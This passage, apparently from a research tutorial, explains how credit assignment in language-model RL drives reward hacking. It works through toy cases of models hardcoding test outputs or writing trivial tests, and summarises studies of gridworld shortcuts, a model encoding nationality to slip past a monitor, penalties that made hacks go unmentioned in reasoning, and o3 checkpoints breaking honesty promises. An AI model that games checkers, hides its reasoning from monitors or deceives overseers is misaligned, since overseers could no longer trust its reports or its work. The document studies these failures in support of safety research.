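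A shuffled-credit control keeps the amount and concentration of credit the same but moves it to random positions. If the shuffled version does as well as the original, the gain comes from something other than knowing which steps mattered, such as larger updates or fewer trained tokens. The random-selection test that reproduced part of S-trace's gain was this kind of control.

Finally, most of the gains in dispute are about as large as the difference between two runs of the same method. The prompt filter's gain on Qwen3-1.7B over six seeds did not replicate on eighteen new seeds. On Qwen3-0.6B, its 1.7-point gain over 54 seeds had an interval from 1.2 to 2.1 points, which implies that the gain varied by about 1.7 points from seed to seed. With three seeds, the same variation would give an interval of about four points on either side. Evaluation also adds noise. When Zhou and colleagues retested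 the same trained models, scores moved by between −0.04 and +0.16, so they compared credit rules only within a single evaluation batch.

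## How credit rules affect reward hacking and the chain of thought

Reward hacking is when a model exploits a gap in the checker to earn the reward without doing the task. The comparisons so far don't account for this, because they treat a higher reward as a better result. When a model hacks the reward, a credit rule that pinpoints the tokens that raised the chance of reward will pinpoint the tokens that exploited the gap, and training will reinforce them.

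### A hacking example

Suppose a coding model writes an honest solution with probability 0.9, and honest solutions pass the tests 40% of the time. With probability 0.1, it exploits the tests, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs, and always passes. The value of the prompt is 0.9 · 0.4 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.46. The advantage is 1 − 0.46 = +0.54 for the exploit and 0.4 − 0.46 = −0.06 for the honest choice.

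| Rollout | Probability | Outcome-only credit | Exact advantage of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit, passes | 0.10 | +0.54 | +0.54 |
| Honest, passes | 0.36 | +0.54 | −0.06 |
| Honest, fails | 0.54 | −0.46 | −0.06 |

Outcome-only credit for the honest choice averages 0.4 · 0.54 − 0.6 · 0.46 = −0.06, which matches the exact advantage. If a single logit controls the odds of exploiting, the average update raises it by 0.054 under either rule. The variance is 0.021 with exact advantages and 0.023 with outcome-only credit. These are close because most of the noise at this choice comes from whether the policy sampled an exploit. Exact advantages remove more noise at the other tokens, which may let a trainer use a higher learning rate. The model may then learn to hack sooner, although accurate credit does not change which strategy earns more reward.

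At a learning rate of 1, the average update takes about 44 steps to raise the exploit's probability from 10% to 90%. As the exploit becomes more common, the measured pass rate climbs from 46% towards 100%, while the share of problems the model really solves falls from 36% towards zero. If only one rollout in a thousand had used the exploit at the start, the first average update would have been 90 times smaller, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight rollouts would have contained an exploit. How soon hacking becomes common therefore depends heavily on how often the untrained model tries it.

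The honest strategy becomes less common even though it often works, because credit depends on how each choice compares with the average. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar result for competing honest strategies. Its equations resemble the replicator dynamics of evolutionary biology, in which a type spreads only if it does better than the population average. Training can therefore suppress a correct but specialised method in favour of one that works more widely.

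Better tests can discourage a model from learning an exploit in cases where better credit assignment does not. The tests have to catch enough exploits that exploiting passes less often than an honest attempt. If honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, the tests must catch more than 60% of exploits, but if honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, catching more than 10% is enough. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tool-use tasks with tempting shortcuts and found that simple changes to the environment, such as removing a folder of grader metadata that contained the answers, cut the exploit rate by 88% without lowering task success. The study tested finished models, so it shows how often models take an available shortcut, not how removing the shortcut affects training.

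### How biased credit changes the target

Biased credit can make a strategy look better or worse than the checker's reward would. Suppose a critic has not yet learned about the exploit and predicts 0.3 after it, perhaps because hardcoded outputs look like unfinished code. With one-step bootstrapping, the exploit gets credit of 0.3 − 0.46 = −0.16, below the honest choice's −0.06, so training moves away from the exploit. This protection is accidental and probably brief, because the critic trains on the actual rewards. Once it learns that exploits always pass, the exploit's credit returns to +0.54.

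Bias can also create an incentive to hack where the checker provides none. Suppose an agent can fix a bug honestly in 30 more turns and pass 90% of the time, or tamper with the tests in 5 turns and pass 60% of the time. Without discounting, the honest fix is better. With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, its expected return falls to 0.19, below the 0.46 for tampering. Step scores that models can inflate by adding or merging steps cause a similar problem. Potential-based shaping avoids this because it leaves the best policy unchanged, but for the same reason it cannot remove an exploit that the checker rewards.

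People who write reward functions introduce a related bias. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often combine what a person ultimately wants with that person's beliefs about how to get it. For example, a bonus for running the tests rewards a means to working code, and an agent can collect it even if the code doesn't work.

### Step-level credit in safety gridworlds

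In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested whether finer-grained credit assignment prevents reward hacking. They turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small grid puzzles, into text for language models. In some puzzles, the agent's training reward differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted. In Absent Supervisor, the short route to the goal crosses a tile where the agent loses points only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, but it can also collect points by stepping back and forth over one arrow tile.

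Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO. On Boat Race, the two largest models learned to step back and forth, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. Completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 45. On Absent Supervisor, the 14B model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. The untrained models scored near the minimum on both measures, so the gap between observed and hidden reward appeared during training.

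Çağatan and Zhao then replaced GRPO with GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state. The training curves barely changed on Absent Supervisor or on Island Navigation, a puzzle about reaching a goal without stepping into water. They conclude that credit assignment is not the main problem, because the model never tries the safe policy, so step-level comparisons have nothing to reward. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut, and giving the model a longer history of its own moves did not help. A small bonus for random behaviour had no effect on the failures, and one ten times larger made the outputs incoherent.

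Lack of exploration explains Island Navigation well. The smaller models mistook water for the goal, and an episode that ends early in the water collects fewer penalties than one spent wandering. Reaching the goal would have earned more, but the models rarely got there. Lack of exploration isn't needed to explain Absent Supervisor, because the shortcut earns more observed reward than the safe route when the supervisor is away. A trainer that sampled both routes and credited every step exactly would still favour the shortcut. This agrees with the coding example, though the comparison covers only one puzzle in which the observed and hidden rewards differ. The comparison also leaves out Boat Race, where finer credit might have helped, since Çağatan and Zhao say that GRPO gives an almost complete lap much the same signal as an exploit.

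### MONA and the planning horizon

Some reward hacks take several steps, with early actions preparing a later reward. Accurate credit is good at finding them, since its purpose is to pass a late reward back to the actions that made it possible. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deliberately block that path. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and it changes ordinary reinforcement learning in two ways:

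1. It trains each step only on the reward for that step, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0 between steps instead of the usual 1.
2. It adds an approval reward to each step, in which an overseer estimates how useful the action will be later. The overseer may be a person, a learned model or a hand-written rule, but must judge without observing what the action actually led to.

In a two-step version of the coding example, the model first writes tests, then writes code that the trainer grades with those tests. It writes thorough tests 90% of the time and trivial ones 10% of the time. Both kinds are valid and earn a reward of 1 at the first step. The code then passes thorough tests 40% of the time and trivial tests always. Ordinary training adds the later reward to the first step's credit, so writing trivial tests has an advantage of +0.54. Under MONA without approval, both kinds earn 1 and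 neither has an advantage. If the overseer adds 0.3 for thorough tests, they have an advantage of +0.03 and trivial tests have −0.27.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this set-up with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and also tried two others:

| Task | Multi-step hack under ordinary training | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code | Tests so simple that passing them is trivial | Varied tests that represent the problem |
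| Summarise a loan application, then decide | Nationality hidden in the summary in a coded form that a monitor misses | Summary and decision that do not use nationality |
| Push blocks into a hole in a gridworld | Block the camera, then score twice | Score with one block |

Ordinary training produced the hack in all three tasks, and MONA did not. Over ten random seeds of the test-writing task, ordinary training achieved high measured reward but did poorly on held-out, high-quality tests. MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the held-out tests, without any additional ability to detect the hacks. More accurate approval improved the results, but even noisy approval worked well. Multi-step hacking returned when the approval depended on observed outcomes.

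That last result means MONA conflicts with most methods for assigning credit accurately. Sampling continuations from a prefix and averaging their rewards measures what an action leads to, including any exploit it sets up. Farquhar and colleagues rule out several kinds of automatic step feedback for this reason. The overseer has to predict how useful an action will be without seeing the outcomes that accurate credit relies on.

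MONA's drawback is that the model learns only those long-term plans that the overseer can recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to leading players but proved brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve it. Go's reward is exactly right, so a strange move that wins is a good move, but when the reward is flawed, a strange high-scoring strategy could be a discovery or a hack, and MONA keeps the model from learning either. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for present systems, where they consider the danger from incomprehensible strategies limited. Their largest models wrote only two steps per episode, so it is unknown how much capability models would lose under MONA in long agent tasks.

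MONA also has limits that more computation would not remove. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later ones. It can therefore still learn to win approval with an action that only looks useful. They also define a step as ending at a reward or a response from the environment, so a single 10,000-token solution is one step. MONA therefore changes nothing in ordinary mathematics training with one checked answer, and it would not prevent the exploit in the original coding example.

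### How credit reaches the chain of thought

Reasoning models usually write a chain of thought before their answer, and a checker typically scores only the answer. The policy gradient multiplies the reward by the gradient of every token's log-probability, including the tokens in the reasoning. Suppose the model decides, in one sentence of its reasoning, to hardcode the outputs, and always follows through. That sentence raises the chance of passing from 0.46 to 1, so exact credit gives +0.54 to the sentence and zero to the code that follows. Outcome-only credit gives +0.54 to both. Both rules therefore reinforce the reasoning that led to the exploit, even though that reasoning isn't scored.

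Credit also spreads to features of the text that did not help at all. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this trait hitchhiking, and describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s score how strongly a response shows some trait, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the trait's score for a given text is fixed, then

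change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

The new average of s is the old policy's average of ω · s. The average of ω is 1, so subtracting the old average of s leaves the covariance of ω and s. When updates make rewarded responses more probable, traits that tend to accompany reward become more common. In the coding example, suppose 80% of exploits discuss the tests' weakness in their reasoning and no honest solution does. The covariance between reward and such discussion is 0.08 · 1 − 0.46 · 0.08, or about +0.04, so open discussion becomes more common even though no one rewards it directly.

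Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-0.5B with a GRPO-style objective to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. The summed covariances closely matched the measured change. Because the equation is an identity and computing ω requires the updated model, this match confirms that sampling can measure selection, but not that the equation can predict it in advance. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

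How often models admit to hacking in their reasoning varies widely. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of hacking episodes. In one episode, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up performance figures for a machine learning model and described this as producing a valid submission under time pressure. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that, in simpler tasks, models learned to exploit hints pointing to wrong answers more than 99% of the time, but in most settings mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. The difference may come from how much the exploit depends on the reasoning. A model has to plan to fake a submission over several tool calls, but it can copy a hinted answer without planning, so the reward puts little pressure on it to write the hint down.

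Anthropic also tested whether training models to make better use of their reasoning on harder tasks would make that reasoning more complete. Of the hints the model used, the share it mentioned in its reasoning rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. Leaving the reasoning unpenalised therefore does not ensure that it shows how the model reached its answer.

### Penalties on the reasoning and on the output

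A trainer who notices open discussion of exploits may want to penalise it. If the penalty cancels the reward of every exploit that the model discusses openly, the value of the prompt falls to 0.38 and the credits change as follows.

| Strategy | Probability | Credit without the penalty | Credit with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.90 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| Exploit, openly discussed | 0.08 | +0.54 | −0.38 |
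| Exploit, not mentioned | 0.02 | +0.54 | +0.62 |

The penalty at first makes open exploits rarer and honest solutions slightly more common. But silent exploits receive the highest credit, so they become more common until they dominate. More accurate credit assignment would not prevent this, because the penalty has changed the reward.

Google caused something like this by accident in a small run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run. Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model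 did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer read the reasoning, the frequency of these terms stayed about the same throughout training, which supports attributing the drop to the penalty rather than to reinforcement learning in general.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, and hacks with some mention in the reasoning fell from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted hacking-related terms would have shown a large improvement while hacking increased. Google cites the episode as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

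Cheng (2026) quotes these results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* and adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than current models on a benchmark of how well models can control their chain of thought. A model that can do this could more easily keep a plan out of its reasoning. But the Argon run was not part of any production model, so it cannot explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's score.

Penalising only the final output is safer but can still affect the reasoning. OpenAI researchers recommended in 2025 that developers train only against monitors that can't read the chain of thought. Later that year, Jacob Drori and colleagues showed that such training can still make the reasoning less revealing. First, the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to make its output look safe may generalise this to its reasoning. Second, reasoning that looks harmless tends to precede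 output that looks harmless, so a penalty on suspicious output lowers the credit of candid reasoning.

A credit rule can block the second route. The trainer keeps the checker's reward on every token but applies the output penalty only to output tokens, deliberately withholding accurate credit as in MONA. Using separate models for the reasoning and the output addresses the generalisation problem. Drori and colleagues' mitigations gave a better combination of readable reasoning and task performance than ordinary training. Neither mitigation affects silent exploits that the checker rewards.

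### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

Training on reward does not necessarily make a model want reward, as Alex Turner argued in 2022 in *Reward is not the optimization target*. In a policy gradient, the reward is a number that scales an update, and the model does not receive it as an input. Training strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded actions, and those computations need not represent reward. In the coding example, the update strengthens a tendency to hardcode outputs in similar situations, which is different from a general desire for high scores.

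Turner's claim is about reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. For example, such an agent would rather receive reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without receiving reward. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. He has also argued that most reported reward hacking doesn't refute his claim, because hardcoding test answers is an unintended solution to a task and not a search for whatever maximises the reward signal.

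*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) builds on this view. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that influences its actions, and patterns gain or lose influence through selection. Outcome-only credit strengthens every pattern active in a single successful rollout, while exact credit would strengthen only those that raised the chance of success.

One reply to Turner is that his title does not distinguish whether the training algorithm maximises reward from whether the trained policy aims at it. The algorithm does maximise expected reward, since it follows the gradient of that quantity, but the policy it produces may or may not aim at reward. Another reply is that some systems do plan towards reward. AlphaZero, for example, searches for moves that its networks predict will win, and people also plan, at least for important decisions. Turner concedes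 in a 2023 note that his argument does not cover such cases, but critics expect capable future agents to plan in this way.

A third reply is that Turner is right about the mechanism but may be wrong about what it produces. Working out what the grader rewards and doing it is itself a cognitive pattern, and it earns reward in many different environments, so selection could favour it over many narrow habits. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this pattern in checkpoints from OpenAI's o3 training run, which had received no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents with opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then measured how much the copies' behaviour differed.

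In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest, and could finish the work only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so the main effect came from the belief that graders reward honesty, which made the model much less dishonest. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader also rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied.

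Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as sensitivity to beliefs about the grader, whether the model values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal. This is broader than Turner's definition, so their results do not show that o3 would sacrifice task completion for reward. But they make it harder to assume that training produces only narrow habits. The same team found that a copy of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

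The result may not apply to every training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in training data, environments and many other ways, so one failed replication does not identify what caused the difference. If selection explains reward-seeking, then reward-seeking should appear mainly where training includes many environments in which paying attention to the grader earns more reward than simply doing the task.

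## What alignment researchers should learn from this background

Researchers who study reward hacking or preference training need to work out which behaviour a training run is strengthening. Some credit assignment theory helps a lot with this, and some hardly helps. The ranking below is a judgement of how useful the material is for that kind of empirical work, and someone designing new training algorithms would rank it differently.

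1. The policy gradient with baselines comes first, because every reward reaches the model's weights through it. A researcher should be able to take a logged rollout and say which tokens the update makes more likely. Under GRPO, for example, a false start and an exploit get the same positive credit if the response passes. In preference training with PPO, the answer also depends on the critic.
2. γ, λ and the trade-off between bias and variance come next. These settings decide whether credit follows the actual reward or a critic's predictions. A discount can make a quick hack pay better than an honest fix, and a critic copied from a reward model can make responses collapse. Many GRPO runs have neither a critic nor a discount, so this matters less often than the policy gradient.
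3. Shaping invariance takes little time to learn and catches bad reward designs before training starts. The test is whether the added rewards come to the same total whatever the model does. Step scores that a model can collect by writing more steps fail it. The test matters only for runs with intermediate rewards, and a bonus that passes it still leaves the checker's own loopholes open.
4. Hindsight and counterfactual credit are most useful as ways of asking about cause. Their gains as training methods are often hard to attribute, but anyone who says that a sentence led to a hack is making a counterfactual claim. That person has to say what the model would have written otherwise, which policy continues from there and which checker scores the result.

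### What can wait

Alignment researchers can put off studying the proofs that tabular methods converge. These proofs typically assume that the agent visits every state and action repeatedly, and a language model rarely sees the same long prefix twice. Pignatelli and colleagues left tabular and linear methods out of their survey because these scale poorly to complex problems. The proofs still matter to someone designing a new bootstrapping rule, and small tables remain useful in gridworld experiments, where a researcher can compute exact values and check an estimator against them.

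Alignment researchers can also leave for later the off-policy trace corrections, which adjust for rollouts from a different policy than the one being trained. Methods such as Retrace and V-trace weight each later TD error by the product of the probability ratios of the actions in between, usually capping each ratio at 1 so that the product can't explode. They matter for learning from old logs or another model's transcripts, and for training systems in which the model that writes the rollouts lags behind the one being updated. In *Lecture 4* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert says a slight lag is usually fine.

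Deep Q-learning is in a similar position. Yang and colleagues found that value-based methods and off-policy critics are largely unexplored for language models. They suggest these gaps as research topics but don't claim that each one needs filling. Algorithm designers therefore have a reason to learn these methods, but the methods won't help much with a GRPO run in which the model has started to hack its reward.

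### Exercise: read a training configuration

The task is to say what credit each token will get under these settings.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Group size | 8 |
| Critic | None |
| γ | 1 |
| λ | 0.95 |
| Clipping range | 0.2 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 |
| Process-reward weight | 0.5 |
| Loss mask | Keeps only the model's own tokens |
| Loss average | Within each response, then over responses |

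The checker gives each response 0 or 1 at the end. A scorer rates every step from 0 to 1. A step's process credit is its score minus the group's average score at the same position. In this group, two of the eight responses are right, and the average step score is 0.5.

The λ setting has no effect, because without a critic there are no TD errors for it to weight. The outcome credit depends only on the group's rewards, which have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so right responses get +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. (Lambert's sample code would give +1.62 and −0.54, because PyTorch's default standard deviation divides by 7 instead of 8.) Adding half the process credit gives the following.

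| Tokens | Credit |
|---|---|
| Right response, step scored 0.9 | 1.73 + 0.20 = +1.93 |
| Right response, step scored 0.3 | 1.73 − 0.10 = +1.63 |
| Wrong response, step scored 0.9 | −0.58 + 0.20 = −0.38 |
| Wrong response, step scored 0.3 | −0.58 − 0.10 = −0.68 |
| Prompt, tool output, padding | None |

If all eight responses fail, the outcome credit is zero and only the scorer's process reward trains the model, even though that reward looks minor here. On the hardest problems, the model is therefore rewarded only for getting a high score from the scorer.

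Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch. In later updates, it removes the policy gradient for any token whose probability has already moved 20% in the direction its credit favors.

Averaging the loss then divides the outcome credit by response length. If a right response has 4,000 tokens and a wrong one has 1,000, the credit per token is about +0.0004 and −0.0006, respectively, so each token in the wrong response gets more weight. Lambert (2026), in *Q&A 1*, warns that people use "token-level" for both a reward for each token and a loss averaged over tokens. Averaging the loss changes these weights but adds no information about which tokens helped.

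Adding a critic would make the choice of λ matter, and at 0.95 nearly all the credit in a long response would come from the critic's predictions. The penalty for drifting from the reference model would also need attention, because GRPO usually adds it to the loss as a separate term, while PPO for preference training subtracts it from each token's reward. With the PPO approach and λ near 1, an early token is partly penalized for drift that happens much later.

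Many PPO trainers also subtract the batch average from the computed advantages. In a large batch, this is close to an ordinary baseline and does little harm. But subtracting an average from the step rewards before summing them led the models in the PURE and ScalePRM experiments to write only one step.

### Exercise: diagnose a run

As a coding model trains under the configuration above, its pass rate on the training tests rises from 46% to 80%, while its solve rate on held-out problems, graded with thorough hidden tests, falls from 36% to 13%. These figures come from the earlier coding example, in which the share of exploits grows from 10% to 67%.

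Researchers can check for some problems without any theory. Lambert lists bugs that don't stop training but make the model learn the wrong thing, such as placing a reward on the wrong token or counting prompt tokens in the loss. He also lists warning signs, including responses that keep getting longer, a collapse in the randomness of the model's outputs, and clipping on more than half of the tokens.

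Shen and colleagues suggest asking whether a failure comes from how the trainer samples and reuses rollouts or from how it rewards them. Researchers can find out here by also running thorough tests on the training problems. If the responses pass the training tests but fail the thorough ones, the failure comes from the reward. If they pass both and the model fails only on new problems, it has probably memorised the training problems, and studying how credit was assigned won't help much.

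If the reward is at fault, the next step is to log the outcome and process parts of the per-token advantages separately and read the fifty steps with the most credit. If the process part has grown while the outcome part has stayed flat, the process scorer is probably the cause. In one of these steps, the model might write that the tests check only three inputs, so a lookup table will pass. The outcome part is the same for every token in the response, so it doesn't show whether that sentence contributed to the reward.

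Researchers can test a sentence's effect by cutting the response just before and just after it, sampling 64 continuations from each cut, and grading them with both the training tests and the thorough tests. In the toy example, 80% of continuations from before the sentence pass the training tests and 13% pass the thorough ones, compared with 100% and 0% after it. The standard errors before the cut are about 5 and 4 points, so both changes are larger than the noise. A second batch of 64 from the same prefix shows directly how much the results vary between batches.

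If the pass rate is already 100% before the sentence, the model committed to the exploit earlier and the sentence only describes that decision. A binary search for the point where the pass rate jumps locates the commitment in about 14 cuts for a 10,000-token response, as long as there is only one jump.

Resampling shows what raises the reward, but not which part of the credit rule caused the model to learn it. To find out, researchers can restart from an early checkpoint and train three versions: one with the original credit, one with the process credits shuffled among the steps of each response, and one with credit based only on the outcome.

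| Original | Shuffled | Outcome only | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | Hacks | Hacks | The tests reward the exploit |
| Hacks | Honest | Honest | The scorer favours particular steps of the exploit |
| Hacks | Hacks | Honest | Whole responses collect process credit for something other than solving the problem |

Each version needs several seeds, since a run that shows no exploit may just not have found it yet. Zhang proposes a standard form, the CA-ID Card, for recording such claims. For the suspect sentence, the card would list the sentence as the unit, the policy's own alternatives from the same prefix as the comparison, and fresh continuations as the evidence. It would also list the result that would refute the claim, which here is a difference no larger than the one between two identically sampled batches.

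### A replication for one person

Whether finer credit makes a model learn an exploit sooner is still largely untested. The coding example predicts little difference at the choice itself. One person could test this on an open model:

1. Use Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K. dunkeln (2026), in *SymPy-RLVR*, describes a personal project at this scale, which began with a model that solved 22% of the problems after supervised training.
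2. Write a lenient checker that accepts a response if the right number appears anywhere in its last line, so that listing several numbers pays. Write a strict one that allows only a single number, and use it to measure real accuracy.
3. Fine-tune the model briefly until about 10% of its responses list several numbers. Otherwise most groups of eight will contain no exploit to reinforce.
4. Train four versions on the same token budget. One is GRPO with the strict checker and one is GRPO with the lenient checker. The third adds segment credit to the lenient version, from one continuation at each of five cuts, and the fourth shuffles that segment credit within each response.
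5. Every ten updates, record the lenient reward, the strict accuracy, the share of responses that list several numbers, and the response length.
6. Run five seeds of each version, and write down the expected result beforehand.

A GRPO run with this model took 0.43 hours in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, so twenty runs would take about nine hours, plus evaluation. The versions with continuations will make fewer than a third as many updates, so the comparison should include exploit rates by update as well as by token. If segment credit spreads the exploit much faster per update and shuffled credit doesn't, accurate credit speeds up hacking and the toy prediction is wrong.

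With five seeds, researchers can detect only a large difference. Manning's *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning* warns that such runs vary noticeably from one seed to another. Lambert recommends starting with Hugging Face's TRL library and using Open Instruct for research and reproduction. Anyone who wants to add a critic can begin with NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, which includes a script for training on mathematics problems.

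### What existing courses cover

Cameron Wolfe's guide to reinforcement learning for language models lists Sutton and Barto's textbook, OpenAI's Spinning Up and Lambert's RLHF Book, but the three begin with very different material. Sutton and Barto spend the first part of their book on problems small enough for their values to fit in a table, and reach policy gradients in chapter 13 of 17. Spinning Up largely skips these tabular methods, derives the policy gradient early and has students implement algorithms for simulated control tasks. Lambert assumes only basic knowledge of language modelling and machine learning, and treats Sutton and Barto as related reading.

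Training programmes for alignment researchers differ in the same way. ARENA (2026), a London bootcamp whose alumni have joined Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, teaches the classical methods. Quarel's *Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a set of lecture slides from an early round of the bootcamp, covers bandits, tabular learning, SARSA and Q-learning. The ARENA exercises go from bandits through DQN and PPO on CartPole, a pole-balancing game, to preference training. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, by contrast, lists an introduction to policy gradients only among its optional resources.

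No course has shown that it teaches the right amount of theory. After the June 2026 round, ARENA participants rated their grasp of core concepts at 8.1 out of 10, up from 4.0, and estimated that learning the week's material on their own would have taken 3.3 weeks. These figures reflect participants' confidence and don't show whether they could diagnose reward hacking in a training run.

For that job, Lambert's shorter route seems closer to right. A student who skips DQN misses practice with replay buffers, which language model training rarely uses. But skipping generalized advantage estimation (GAE) would be a mistake. Manning's summary of Lambert's chapter describes GAE as less central now that GRPO and RLOO do without a value function, but agent training has since started using critics again.

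The classical courses leave out what is specific to text. A reader who learns TD learning from Sutton and Barto's examples, where states recur, will expect bootstrapping to help more than it does on text. Lambert's lectures cover many of the missing practical details, such as masking and length weighting, but he leaves reward hacking to a later lecture. Neither his outline for *Lecture 3* of the RLHF Book nor ARENA's topic list for its reinforcement learning week includes shaping invariance or hindsight credit.

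ARENA does teach something close to counterfactual credit, but in a different chapter. The new alignment science material it announced after the January 2026 round includes exercises on thought anchors, which are sentences that strongly affect how a chain of thought ends. Researchers find them by resampling from the text before and after each sentence. Someone who does these exercises straight after the reinforcement learning week will have practised the central step of the diagnosis above.
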